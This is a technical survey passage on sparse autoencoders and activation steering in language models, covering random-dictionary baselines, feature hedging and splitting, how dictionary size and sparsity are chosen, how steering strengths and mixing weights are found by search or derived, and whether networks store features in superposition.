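The true directions in a language model are unknown, so researchers rely on indirect scores to evaluate dictionaries. Korznikov and colleagues tested how well a dictionary can score when training has little influence over its directions. They trained SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with 73,728 latents and about 160 active per token, and compared them with three restricted versions. The table gives the results for BatchTopK.

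| Version | Variance explained | Probe using one latent | Probe using five latents | Editing score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| latent directions kept near a random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| latent directions frozen at random | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| encoder frozen at random | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

The probe columns show how accurately a classifier can detect a labelled concept, such as the language of a text, from the best few latents. Guessing scores 0.5. The editing score measures whether swapping latents can change one fact about a city, such as its country, without changing others, such as its language. In another test, a language model describes a latent in words and then predicts when it is active. The version kept near its random start scored 0.88 on this test, and the fully trained version scored 0.90.

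With tens of thousands of latents, some will correlate with almost any concept by chance, so a good score from the best latent does little to show whether the dictionary learned the concept. But the claim that random dictionaries match trained ones needs qualifying, because no single restricted version comes close on every test. The frozen random directions that do well on probing explain far less variance and work poorly for editing. They also contained some information about the model, because the researchers drew them to match the covariance of its activations. In 30 comparisons across two models, the trained SAEs were significantly better at reconstruction in all 30, at single-latent probing in 21, and at editing in 20. At a later layer of Gemma, every version scored between 0.49 and 0.51 on editing, so that test could barely distinguish them.

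The best-performing version was also less random than it sounds, because its directions only had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points. A direction of the form 0.8r + 0.6g, where r is the random start and g is a perpendicular feature direction, meets this requirement and has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the feature, compared with about 0.02 by chance in 2,304 dimensions. These latents could therefore have learned a good deal about the model's features. Raising the required similarity to 0.95 limits the learned part to about 0.31. Explained variance then fell to 0.69, but the probing and editing scores fell only slightly, to 0.64 and 0.68. This stricter result is better evidence that high scores are too easy to get.

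Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the evaluations rather than a judgment of SAEs, and the data support that reading. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* reached a similar conclusion by randomising the network instead of the dictionary.

Agreement between separately trained dictionaries is stronger evidence that they have learned real features. If two latents each kept a similarity of 0.8 with their own unrelated random starting directions and both picked up the same feature, their similarity to each other would be only about 0.36. But Peng and colleagues cite Paulo and Belrose's finding that SAEs trained on the same data learn different features when only the random seed changes.

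### Too few latents, or too few active at once

The dictionary's settings add errors of their own, even when the features are perpendicular and there is no superposition. Suppose a dictionary has a latent for feature A but none for feature B, with perpendicular directions a and b of length 1. The reconstruction then lacks B's contribution. Training can make up for part of this by changing the direction of A's latent from a to a + tb and adding a constant c to the offset along b. The remaining error along b is the average of

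(f_B − c − t f_A)².

This is a linear regression of B on A, so the best t is the covariance of the two features divided by the variance of A. If both features are 0 or 1 and equally common, t equals their correlation. A correlation of 0.3 then turns A's latent into a + 0.3b and reduces the error from the missing feature by 9 percent. A negative correlation gives a negative t. The latent keeps the correct direction, a, only when the features are uncorrelated and t is therefore zero.

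This merging of correlated features is called feature hedging. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows that it also happens when the dictionary is large enough but the limit on active latents is too low. A feature then has its own latent, but the limit often keeps that latent switched off. Its example is a latent for French poetry that acquires a meaningless negative component of "Harry Potter" because the two rarely appear together.

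Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's main experiment used 50 perpendicular features in 100 dimensions, with 11 active on average. An SAE that was allowed 11 active latents recovered every feature. An SAE that was limited to five mixed features together in every latent, and its error was 2.73. An SAE built by hand from the true directions, with the same limit of five, had an error of 4.88. Researchers who compare SAEs by their error at a given sparsity would therefore reject the correct dictionary. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also prove that when the limit is too low, the correct dictionary isn't even a local minimum of the error, so training that started there would move away from it.

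Setting the limit too high also caused mixing, but many latents remained correct. This mistake was also easier to correct during training than setting the limit too low. SAEs that began with a limit of 20 and ended at 11 found the right features, while those that began at 2 and ended at 11 did not fully recover.

A small dictionary also affects how features split. Peng and colleagues give the example of a parent feature "pet" with two children, "dog" and "cat". If training assigns one latent to this family, it is mostly "pet" with a little of each child. If training assigns two, the best choice is "pet plus dog" and "pet plus cat", so no latent is active for pets in general. With three, the dictionary can represent all three features. A general latent can therefore disappear as the dictionary grows, which researchers call feature splitting.

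Splitting is often harmless. Chanin and colleagues found an SAE with one latent for words starting with a capital L and another for those starting with a lowercase l, and a probe that used both detected the letter well. But splitting means that a single latent may not be a basic unit. Bussmann and colleagues trained a second SAE on the directions of the first and broke a latent for Einstein into parts such as "German", "physicist" and "starts with E".

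### Why researchers sweep the settings

Researchers can't use the training loss to choose an SAE's dictionary size or sparsity. A larger dictionary can include every latent in a smaller one, so its lowest possible error is never higher. Raising the limit on active latents also never raises the lowest possible error. With an L1 penalty, sparsity depends on the penalty's weight, λ, and losses at different values of λ aren't comparable because λ is part of the loss. Researchers therefore train many SAEs with different settings and choose among them by other criteria.

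Templeton and colleagues varied the number of latents and the number of training steps and found that the loss fell roughly as a power law in the amount of computation. At larger budgets, the best number of latents grew somewhat faster than the best number of steps. They had no gold standard for the quality of a dictionary, so they used the loss with λ set to 5, because low losses at that value tended to go with interpretable latents. They wrote that they had little confidence that this measure was optimal.

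Gao and colleagues fitted similar curves for the error as a function of both dictionary size and the number of active latents. These curves help in planning a large training run, but their exponents and constants come from fitting the measurements, and no theory explains their values. Because the curves are power laws, they also don't identify a size at which the dictionary is complete.

The number of latents in an SAE is also a poor measure of how many features it has found. In the SAE with 34 million latents for Claude 3 Sonnet, about 65 percent of the latents were never active in a sample of ten million tokens, compared with 2 percent in the SAE with one million latents.

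SAEs leave part of every activation vector unexplained. The three SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet explained at least 65 percent of the variance, and the trained SAEs for layer 12 of Gemma explained about 85 percent. The remainder, sometimes called dark matter, could consist of rare features, many weak features, curved features or noise. Engels and colleagues found that some of it does not decompose linearly. If that is right, adding latents will not remove it entirely.

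Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose a guide for setting an SAE's sparsity that doesn't need labelled data. Latents that mix features share components, so the guide is the average absolute cosine similarity over all pairs of latent directions. In their toy model, this average was lowest when the number of active latents matched the true number of active features. It also had a clear minimum in Llama-3.2-1B, but in layer 5 of Gemma-2-2B it was nearly flat over a wide range. In both models, the average rose sharply once fewer than about 200 latents were active, and probing worked best just above that point. Many public SAEs allow fewer than 100 latents to be active.

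The method still requires training an SAE at each setting before measuring the overlap. It also assumes that the network's own directions barely overlap. For a network like Prieto and colleagues' autoencoders, which gave correlated words overlapping directions, the dictionary with the least overlap might not be the right one. There may also be no single correct setting. With 750 active latents in Gemma, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso saw signs that some latents had become cleaner while others had become more mixed. In the toy model, however, JumpReLU SAEs settled near the true number of active latents over a wide range of penalties, perhaps because each latent has its own threshold.

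### What larger dictionaries keep

Peng and colleagues argue that we should expect much of the variation in SAEs across seeds, sizes and sparsity levels if atomic features exist and the dictionary is too small for all of them. This is their reply to the doubt, raised by that variation, that SAEs find anything that belongs to the network.

Order the features by how often they are active, p₁ ≥ p₂ ≥ …, and let T(n) be the sum of the frequencies of all features after the n-th. Their "recovery principle" guarantees that a dictionary with n latents recovers feature i if

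pᵢ ≥ C × T(n),

where C is a constant that doesn't depend on n or on the total number of features. As n grows, T(n) shrinks, so the dictionary recovers a growing list of features, starting with the most common. The proof assumes that exactly k features are active on every input, that the dictionary allows exactly k, and that any feature sometimes occurs without any given other one. It also assumes that the SAE's error is within a constant factor of the best possible for its size.

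The theorem guarantees recovery of relatively few features. If the feature frequencies follow a power law, with pᵢ proportional to 1/iᵅ and α above 1, the guarantee covers on the order of n^(1 − 1/α) features for an SAE with n latents. For α = 2 and 131,072 latents, that is about 360, up to a constant factor. In simulations, SAEs recovered a much larger share. The failures in Korznikov and colleagues' first test don't contradict the theorem, because a dictionary of the full size could in principle reach zero error, and the SAEs tested were far from that, leaving a third of the variance unexplained.

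Peng and colleagues also prove a version for hierarchies, in which a large enough dictionary has latents for both parent and child. This seems to conflict with absorption, but the two results differ in an assumption about strength. If the parent has value f_P and the child f_C, the identity behind absorption becomes

f_P a + f_C b = (f_P − δf_C)a + f_C(b + δa).

The parent latent's activation, f_P − δf_C, must never be negative. Chanin and colleagues' toy features always have equal strength, so δ can rise to 1, which makes the parent latent's activation zero whenever the child feature is active. Peng and colleagues let the child be many times stronger than the parent on some inputs, which rules out any positive δ. Researchers could estimate the strengths of real parent and child features for labelled pairs, such as first letters and words, to help decide which result applies to language models.

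To test the theory, Peng and colleagues trained TopK SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. About 70 percent of the directions in the SAEs with 4,096 latents matched a direction in every larger SAE with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Common features were more likely to persist, as the theory predicts. Between SAEs trained on different collections of text, 26 to 59 percent of directions matched. At most 15 percent of principal components did, and usually about 1 percent, so similar data alone don't explain the agreement.

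The test of hierarchies used first letters, places and species. On average, SAEs with 65,536 or 131,072 latents detected features best at every level. In one example, a parent feature disappeared and then returned as the number of latents increased. The best latent for the initial letter "a" was active on 96 percent of the cases starting with "ab" in an SAE with 512 latents, 24 percent with 2,048 latents and 95 percent with 131,072.

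However, the larger SAEs also had more active latents per input, 128 compared with 32 for the smallest. When the researchers allowed the small SAEs as many active latents as the largest, the dip disappeared. They conclude that splitting may come mainly from limiting the number of active latents too strictly. This may also explain why Chanin and colleagues saw more absorption in wider dictionaries, although their SAEs used a different architecture and a different kind of model.

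The results are good evidence that SAEs find something reproducible, and they count against the view that dictionaries simply become finer as they grow. They are weaker evidence that the directions found are exactly the ones the network uses. In the regression example above, the latent a + 0.3b has a cosine similarity of 0.96 with the true direction a, so two dictionaries could share this error and still pass a threshold of 0.7. The error is also reproducible, because the correlations in the data determine its size. The tests cover only embedding models, and Peng and colleagues suggest repeating them on residual streams.

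Researchers have found clusters of latents with similar directions in SAEs. In Claude 3 Sonnet, for example, the latents near the one for the Golden Gate Bridge include latents for Alcatraz and other places in San Francisco. Peng and colleagues suggest that such latents overlap because each contains part of a common feature for the region. Their theory predicts that an SAE with enough latents, and enough of them active at once, would separate that feature out. For latents that detect two-letter beginnings such as "ab" and "ap", the median cosine similarity fell from 0.144 with 32,768 latents to 0.008 with 131,072. If the same happens in language models, some of the geometry that researchers have measured in SAEs comes from the SAEs rather than the networks.

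### Deriving the settings from feature frequencies

The recovery principle suggests how one might calculate the settings. The average number of active features is the sum of their frequencies. A dictionary that holds the n most common features should therefore have

p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ

latents active on average, so the right sparsity depends on the size. The features left out should cause an error roughly proportional to T(n), if they are nearly perpendicular and similar in strength. For frequencies proportional to 1/iᵅ with α above 1, the sum levels off as n grows and the error falls in proportion to 1/n^(α − 1).

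One number, α, would then predict the frequencies of the latents, the best sparsity at each size and the exponent of the scaling curve. Researchers could estimate α separately from each of these and check whether the estimates agree. If they did, researchers could choose the sparsity of a large SAE by training only a few small ones. Any error that stayed constant as n grew would need a different explanation.

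One reason to expect disagreement is that absorption lowers the measured frequency of general features. Another is that an autoencoder can use more and more latents to represent a curve without finding any new concept. The calculation also doesn't determine where the list of features ends, because that depends on which features the network stores.

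## Why steering strengths and mixing weights are found by search

To steer a model, for example to make its writing more formal, researchers have to choose how much of a direction to add to its activations. Too little has no visible effect, and too much makes the text incoherent. Adding several directions at once requires a weight for each. If activations were exactly linear, a short formula would give all these numbers. Its assumptions don't hold in real models, so researchers try many values and keep the one that works best.

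### Weights from a table of overlaps

Suppose that an activation vector is an exact sum of known feature directions wⱼ, and that later layers read feature i through its inner product with a vector vᵢ. Adding α₁w₁ + α₂w₂ + … then changes the reading of feature i by

⟨vᵢ, w₁⟩α₁ + ⟨vᵢ, w₂⟩α₂ + …

Shi and colleagues write M for the table of these overlaps. If α is the list of weights and Δ the list of wanted changes, then Mα = Δ, and the weights are

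α = M⁻¹Δ.

As an illustration, let "formal" and "cheerful" have directions of length 1 with a cosine similarity of 0.4, and let each direction serve as its own readout. The formula becomes two equations:

α₁ + 0.4α₂ = Δ₁ and 0.4α₁ + α₂ = Δ₂.

Adding 5 of each direction would raise both readings by 7, because each direction also adds 2 to the other's reading. Raising both by 5 takes 3.57 of each. Raising only the "formal" reading by 5 takes adding 5.95 of its direction and subtracting 2.38 of the "cheerful" direction, which cancels the "formal" direction's effect on the "cheerful" reading.

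When two directions are close together, a small error in the measured cosine can make the calculated weights badly wrong. With a measured cosine of 0.9, raising only "formal" by 5 takes weights of 26.3 and −23.7. If the true cosine is 0.8, those weights change the two readings by 7.4 and −2.6 instead of 5 and 0. The same size of error has less effect when the directions are further apart. If the measured cosine is 0.4 and the true one is 0.5, the changes are 4.8 and 0.6.

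When a network has more features than dimensions, the rank of M is smaller than the number of features, so M has no inverse and no choice of weights can control every reading. At best, the weights can fix a few readings and keep the changes in the others small. For a single feature read along its own direction, this is the same problem as finding the readout with the least interference, so the minimum that Borobia and colleagues derived also applies here. With a million features in 4,096 dimensions, raising a typical feature by 5 must shift the others by about 0.08 each. Each shift may be harmless alone, but a later layer could add many of them up.

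### Unknown directions and missing features

Researchers usually get a steering direction by taking the decoder direction of an SAE latent, or by subtracting the average activation on texts without a trait from the average on texts with it. Either direction can be wrong, because latents can absorb or mix features, as the previous section showed, and a difference of means contains everything that differs between the two sets of texts. For example, if the formal texts are also longer, the vector for "formal" partly represents length.

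Adding a latent's direction may have little effect even when the latent detects its concept well. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) distinguishes latents that respond to the input from latents that change the output. One latent at layer 8 of a Gemma-2 model is active on the word "primary". Raising it moderately had no effect, and raising it strongly made the model write "school" over and over, as if the previous word had been "primary". At the right strength, a latent for "hair" at layer 22 led the model to write a coherent sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess.

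Arad and colleagues find latents that influence the output by amplifying each latent on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and checking whether the words it should promote become more likely. In the first half of the network, latents mostly matched the input and had almost no such effect. In the last third, the pattern reversed. Keeping only latents with an output score of at least 0.9 raised the average number of related words per completion from about 0.5–0.6 to 1.1–1.4.

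Choosing latents by how well their activity correlates with a behaviour is less reliable. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found across several methods and tasks that the latents with the highest statistical scores were not the best set for steering. Latents whose directions resembled a linear probe's steered about equally well, possibly because the SAE had split one feature among them.

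Features that nobody has listed have no row in M, so the formula cannot keep their readings constant. No one would notice a change except through its effect on the output.

### Normalization and later layers

A transformer rescales the residual stream before each block reads it, so a reading depends on the length of the whole vector. Suppose that an activation vector has length 100 and is perpendicular to a unit direction w. After adding αw and rescaling to length 1, the component along w is

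α / √(100² + α²).

This is 0.05 for α = 5, 0.71 for α = 100 and 0.995 for α = 1,000. The original content shrinks to 71 percent of its former share at α = 100 and to 10 percent at α = 1,000. Strong steering therefore weakens every other feature, even those whose directions are perpendicular to w.

In *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) prove that when every position of the prompt is steered, the model's output scores approach a limit as the steering strength α grows, and this limit depends only on the steering vector, not on the prompt. At α = 200, the most likely next words in models steered towards joy included "happiness", "ecstatic" and "laughter".

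Because of the rescaling, the same strength has different effects in different models. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026), which steers how readily a model agrees with its user, tried strengths up to 5,000 for Gemma but only up to 500 for Qwen, whose activations were smaller at the chosen layer. A common remedy, used in *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026), is to express the strength as a multiple of the average activation length. This makes the units comparable, but the researchers still chose the three multiples ("weak", "intermediate" and "strong") in advance.

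The layers after the edit are also nonlinear, so a fixed vector can help on some inputs and hurt on others. If the layers were linear, the vector would shift the difference between two answers' scores by the same amount on every input. Because the effect varies, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) measures the share of inputs on which a vector moves the scores the wrong way.

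*The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) proposes a different rule, in which the effect depends on an axis specific to each input and on the plane perpendicular to it. If θ is the angle between the steering vector and the axis, the effect per unit of length is proportional to

(cos θ)ⁿ(sin θ)ᵐ.

This is largest where tan²θ = m/n, or at 45 degrees if the exponents are equal, and zero for a vector exactly along the axis. The model assumes the product form. If that assumption is roughly right, no single vector has the best angle for every input.

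### Curved concepts and unfamiliar activations

A fixed vector also fails when a concept lies on a curve. Suppose the seven days of the week are equally spaced on a circle of radius 1. Adding the vector from Monday to Tuesday moves Monday forwards one day. Adding the same vector to Friday gives a point about 10 degrees from Thursday and 1.32 from the centre, so Friday moves backwards and ends up outside the circle.

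The direction of the step must therefore depend on the starting point. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) replaces the fixed vector with a field that assigns a direction to each activation. The researchers estimate this field from examples with and without the desired behaviour, treating steering as transport from one population of activations to the other. The strength then also adapts to the activation.

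Points outside the circle are one example of activations that a layer doesn't normally receive. Training shapes how the layer responds to its usual activations, but nothing constrains how it responds to others. *Look But Don't Touch with Sparse Autoencoders for Unlearning in Diffusion Models* (Cassano et al., 2026) studied this problem in image generators. Earlier methods remove a concept from an image by multiplying the activations of the SAE latents that represent it. In one generator, SDXL Turbo, about half of the activations edited this way fell outside the original distribution, and larger multipliers increased the shift.

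The edited images also contained visible artifacts, which Cassano and colleagues counted with the help of a vision-language model. They found fewer artifacts when, instead of multiplying the latents, they replaced the patches containing the concept with patches that had ordinary activations. Since this replacement also removes the concept, the result is good evidence that the unusual activations cause much of the damage. The SAE's latents still correctly located the concept in the image, even where multiplying them was a poor way to remove it.

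### How researchers choose a strength

Templeton and colleagues steered Claude 3 Sonnet by clamping, which means holding a latent at a fixed value c that they chose by hand. The procedure computes the SAE's reconstruction with the latent set to c, then adds back whatever the SAE had failed to reconstruct. If the latent's own activation is z and its direction is u, the result is

h + (c − z)u.

Clamping therefore adds less on tokens where the latent is already active. But c still has to be chosen, and the SAE's training doesn't determine which value will produce good text.

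*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), the largest comparison of steering methods, chose steering strengths by systematic search. It tested 500 concepts at two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. A language model rated each response from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a zero on any of them makes the overall score zero. For each concept, method and layer, the researchers tried 14 steering factors on ten instructions, generating 140 responses. They used five of the instructions to choose the best factor and the other five to measure its score.

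They also tested how well each method detects concepts, using a measure on which 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing.

| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained to detect and to steer | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE latent | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

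The linear probe is nearly the best detector in the table, but it is the worst method for steering. A likely explanation is that a probe learns a readout vector v, whereas steering needs the feature direction w, and the two can differ when features overlap.

With every method, larger factors made the models follow instructions less well. In the later layers, the concept became more prominent as the factor grew, while in the earlier ones it became more prominent at first and then less so. M predicts a straight line in both cases.

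Two later papers argue that the low score for SAEs came largely from choosing poor latents. By filtering latents on their output scores, Arad and colleagues reached 0.546 and 0.470 at the two layers of Gemma-2-9B where Wu and colleagues had reported 0.191 and 0.140. Without the filter, they still scored 0.293 and 0.387, so other differences between the experiments account for part of the gain. The filter also removes concepts whose latents fail it, which makes the test easier.

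In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) labelled latents by matching their activity to the tags users had given posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. On several of the sites' topics, the selected latents scored about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, though below prompting. SAEs with more active latents steered about as well as sparser ones. Jørgensen and Hansen kept at most 50 matches per topic, so their result shows that some latents steer well but leaves open whether a user who starts with a concept will find a latent for it.

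Neither paper derives the steering strength. Jørgensen and Hansen expected different latents to need different strengths, so for each latent they generated 400 responses, 20 at each of 20 strengths between 100 and 575. They describe steering as a controlled form of damage to the model.

Researchers routinely find these settings by search. *Activation Steering the Nan-Shan in Typhoon* (2026) searched for settings that make prose calmer or stormier by generating 4,480 continuations of passages from Joseph Conrad's *Typhoon*, of which it kept eight. Turning calm prose stormy was easier than the reverse, although in a linear model the two changes would need equal and opposite steps. In *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026), which visualises the features of an image generator, the best strength was 50 for the channels of a layer and 500 for SAE latents. *D-Scope* (2026), which studies another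 kind of image generator, reports results at the best strength, which was found separately for each case.

A quick measurement that predicted the right strength would make most of this search unnecessary, but the obvious candidate appears not to work. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) compared steering quality for 50 behaviours with the distance between the average activations with and without each trait, and found no meaningful relationship. The researchers concluded that such statistics can't reliably be used to choose the coefficient.

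*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) reports a better predictor, a score for how accessible a concept is to a linear readout. The score's correlation with the effect of steering was between 0.86 and 0.91 on a controlled set of 24 concept families. Part of this correlation comes from concepts that can be neither read out nor steered, but on the larger models it stayed high after the researchers removed them. The two results are compatible. Distance doesn't measure whether later layers can use a difference, and the second study measured the probability of a single word, which is closer to a linear readout than a judgment of a whole response is. The score predicts which concepts respond to steering, but not how much of each vector to add.

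### Several directions at once

Combining directions makes the search much larger. With ten candidate strengths for each of four traits, there are 10,000 combinations, so researchers usually tune each vector alone and then merge the results by a simple rule. In the example with "formal" and "cheerful", where the aim is to raise both readings by 5, the common rules give these results:

| Rule | Amount of each direction | Change in "formal" | Change in "cheerful" |
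|---|---|---|---|
| add both at full strength | 5 and 5 | 7 | 7 |
| take the average | 2.5 and 2.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| remove the overlap from the second, then add | 3 and 5 | 5 | 6.2 |
| M⁻¹Δ | 3.57 and 3.57 | 5 | 5 |

The first three rules miss the target even though every assumption of the linear formula holds. The third rule's result also depends on which vector comes first.

In *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026) tested such rules on writing styles in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B. They built vectors for 36 traits, such as a formal tone, emojis and rhyme. For each vector, they tried whole-number coefficients from 1 to 5 at two layers, then refined the best one in steps of 0.1. Among the settings that scored at least 75 out of 100 for coherence, they kept the one that produced the strongest trait.

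Some vectors worked poorly even when used alone. Vectors for bullet points, rhetorical questions and a formal tone were among the best in both models, and vectors for rhyme and screenplays were among the worst. Rhyme matters most at the ends of lines, but the vector acts on every token. Many vectors tuned on short questions also lost much of their effect when the model had to summarise a document.

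The researchers then combined two traits at a time. The table gives the average trait score and the coherence score, both out of 100.

| Method | Qwen: traits | Qwen: coherence | Llama: traits | Llama: coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| remove overlap, then add | 46.8 | 36.8 | 56.5 | 56.0 |
| apply at different layers | 49.9 | 40.5 | 53.0 | 47.7 |
| average of tuned vectors | 45.4 | 47.9 | 52.3 | 65.0 |
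| average of unit vectors, layer 16 | 36.5 | 97.0 | 46.2 | 94.5 |
| average of unit vectors, layer 20 | 56.4 | 75.9 | 49.2 | 87.6 |

Trait scores were 16 to 40 points lower than when steering for one trait, and only the averages of unit vectors kept the text coherent. Their strength came from a rule of thumb, twice the average length of the steering vectors at that layer, which beat all the individually tuned coefficients at layer 20 of Qwen. A coefficient that is right for one vector is therefore a poor guide to the right amount in a mixture. The table is a weaker test of the first and third methods than it appears, because both fall back to applying the vectors at different layers whenever the tuned layers differ.

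With four traits, most methods produced no net trait expression, and some made the traits less visible than they are in neutral text. For averages of unit vectors, part of the decline is arithmetic. Each vector gets half of the total strength when there are two and a quarter when there are four. If the vectors are perpendicular, the length of their average also shrinks from 0.71 to 0.5 of the total strength, so the model gets a weaker push overall. This fits the finding that coherence rose as the researchers added traits. Subbiah and colleagues suggest increasing the strength with the number of traits, which would add one more number to tune.

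Other researchers learn the weights from data. Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Attribute Steering of Language Models via Targeted Intervention*, train all the vectors together and give each its own gate, a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the current activation. The edited vector is

h + G₁(h)θ₁ + G₂(h)θ₂ + … ,

where θₜ is the vector for attribute t and Gₜ is its gate. Training moves the activations of poor responses towards those of good ones. Penalties keep the gates closed on good responses, limit how many gates open at once, and push the vectors towards right angles. The method finally rescales the result to the length of the original activation, which removes one way of leaving the usual range.

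A judge model compared answers on helpfulness, correctness, coherence and other qualities. It preferred this method's answers to those of the best competing steering method in 56 percent of comparisons, and to those of a baseline called "Merge" in 74 percent. The gates address a weakness of fixed weights, since the right weights differ from token to token. Pushing the vectors towards right angles has less theoretical support. If the network stores two correlated traits along overlapping directions, perpendicular vectors cannot match both. Perpendicular vectors don't guarantee separate effects either, because M depends on how later layers process them. The method also replaces one strength per vector with three penalty weights that someone has to set.

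Postmus and Abreu (2024), in *Steering Large Language Models using Conceptors*, use a matrix for each behaviour instead of a vector. From example activations, they compute the matrix R of average products between coordinates, and then

C = R(R + a⁻²I)⁻¹,

where a is a setting called the aperture. Steering replaces h with βCh. Along a direction where R has the eigenvalue λ, C multiplies the activation by λ/(λ + a⁻²), so it keeps directions in which the examples are large and suppresses the rest. With the aperture they used, 0.1, a direction with λ = 100 keeps half its size.

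On GPT-J, an older language model, this raised accuracy at naming a country's capital from 32 to 82 percent. Centring the vectors first, a standard correction, narrowed the gap to 64 versus 85 percent. Postmus and Abreu combine two behaviours by applying an AND operation to their matrices, (C₁⁻¹ + C₂⁻¹ − I)⁻¹, which keeps what both allow. This did better than averaging vectors on all three combined tasks, such as giving the antonym of a word in French. They still had to search for β and the aperture at every layer. The tasks also have one-word answers, so the results may not extend to style in long texts.

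### Deriving the strength

The most complete theory of a single strength comes from Taimeskhanov and colleagues. They study a simplified model that has learned the probability of every next word exactly. In this model, concepts are separate sets of words and each context contains only one concept. The steering vector is a difference of means. Let s(z) be the average log-probability of word z after contexts with the concept, minus its average after contexts without it. Since the model's output scores are log-probabilities up to a constant, adding α times the vector multiplies the probability of each word by

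exp(αs(z))

and rescales the results so that they sum to 1. A word becomes more likely as long as s(z) is above the current average of s. That average rises with α, so every word except those with the highest s eventually declines. An invented example of steering towards joy shows the pattern:

| Word | s | α = 0 | α = 1 | α = 2.25 | α = 3 | α = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "ecstatic" | 2 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.34 | 0.60 | 0.94 |
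| "happy" | 1 | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.06 |
| all other words | 0 | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.34 | 0.13 | 0.004 |

The probability of "happy" peaks at a steering strength of α = 2.25, then falls as "ecstatic" becomes more likely. The probability of the concept as a whole keeps rising along an S-shaped curve, while the text becomes less varied. The position of the peak depends on the probabilities before steering, so the best strength differs between prompts.

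When α is near zero, the model's average prediction error rises by α² times half the variance of s. The gain in the concept is roughly proportional to α itself, so a small step can strengthen the concept while adding little error, which is why a useful middle range can exist.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues found the same patterns in eleven language models. The error was U-shaped around zero and levelled off at large strengths, as the limit from normalization implies. The share of responses containing the concept mostly followed an S-curve, except where punctuation marks became the most likely tokens. These laws give only the shape of each curve, so its position has to be measured. They recommend first finding the strength at which the output clearly degenerates, then searching only below it for the strongest effect that keeps quality within a set limit, which shortens the search.

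*In-Distribution Steering* (2025) calculates a separate strength α for every token. It describes examples of the desired behaviour by their average and spread along a few principal components, then adds the largest multiple of the steering vector that keeps the activation within a distance ε of that average. It measures distance in units of the spread, so the condition is a quadratic inequality in α with an exact solution. In one dimension, suppose the examples average 10 with a standard deviation of 2, and the current activation is at 3. With a limit of two standard deviations, the method adds 11 and ends at 14, the far edge of the permitted range. If no multiple of the vector enters the permitted region, the method uses the one that comes closest. This directly addresses unfamiliar activations, but the result depends on ε, and the formula doesn't determine how far from typical is still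 safe.

Two other derivations determine the direction of the edit. *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (2026) takes the activations that have a required alignment with the steering direction and finds the one that changes least, on average, along other feature directions. It uses the covariance of the activations to weight those changes and keeps the vector's length constant. The solution is exact, but the user still has to set the alignment, which means choosing an angle instead of a strength.

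*Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) comes closest to M⁻¹Δ. Given a target vector u and a selected set of latents with directions in the columns of W, its best mixture has weights proportional to

(WᵀW + νI)⁻¹Wᵀu.

WᵀW contains the overlaps between the latents, and Wᵀu contains each latent's overlap with the target. The small number ν keeps the inverse stable when directions nearly coincide, as in the example with a cosine of 0.9. The formula replaces the search over mixing weights, but the derivation then scales the mixture to length 1, so it does not determine the overall strength.

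All of these overlaps come from the directions themselves, but what matters is how the rest of the model responds. A researcher could measure that response by adding a small amount of each vector alone and recording the change in every trait's score. For four traits, four experiments would fill in all sixteen entries of M. Judges' scores are noisy, so each experiment would need many responses, but far fewer than a search over 10,000 combinations. The researcher could then solve for larger and larger changes Δ and compare the predicted scores with the measured ones to find the strength at which the linear formula stops working for those traits.

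## Whether trained networks really are in superposition

The capacity theorems, sparse autoencoders and the steering formula all assume that a network stores more recoverable features than it has dimensions. For years, polysemantic neurons were the main evidence that real networks do this. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* quotes the 2022 toy-model paper, which described its consistency with such neurons as its best validation. In autumn 2026, several researchers reported that neurons in modern networks are much easier to understand than the field had believed, and one of them concluded that superposition was the wrong explanation for the classic examples.

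Superposition may occur in some parts of a network and not in others. A transformer's residual stream is several times narrower than its MLP blocks, and every layer writes to it. Features could therefore outnumber the dimensions of the residual stream without outnumbering the neurons of any MLP block.

### More tokens than dimensions

At its input, a language model can meet the definition of superposition before any training. Suppose that it has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a width of 4,096, and gives each token a random direction of length 1. The largest overlap between two of these directions is about 0.1. Only one token occupies each position, so the readout

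2 × ReLU(⟨wᵢ, h⟩ − 1/2)

returns exactly 1 for the token that is present and 0 for all the others. That makes about twelve recoverable features per dimension. The output end has a similar shape, because the language-model head, which turns the final activation vector into a score for each possible next token, needs a direction for every token in the vocabulary.

Nobody disputes this kind of superposition, but researchers disagree about whether a model also superposes the concepts it forms between the two ends, where several can be active at the same position.

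### Loss and width

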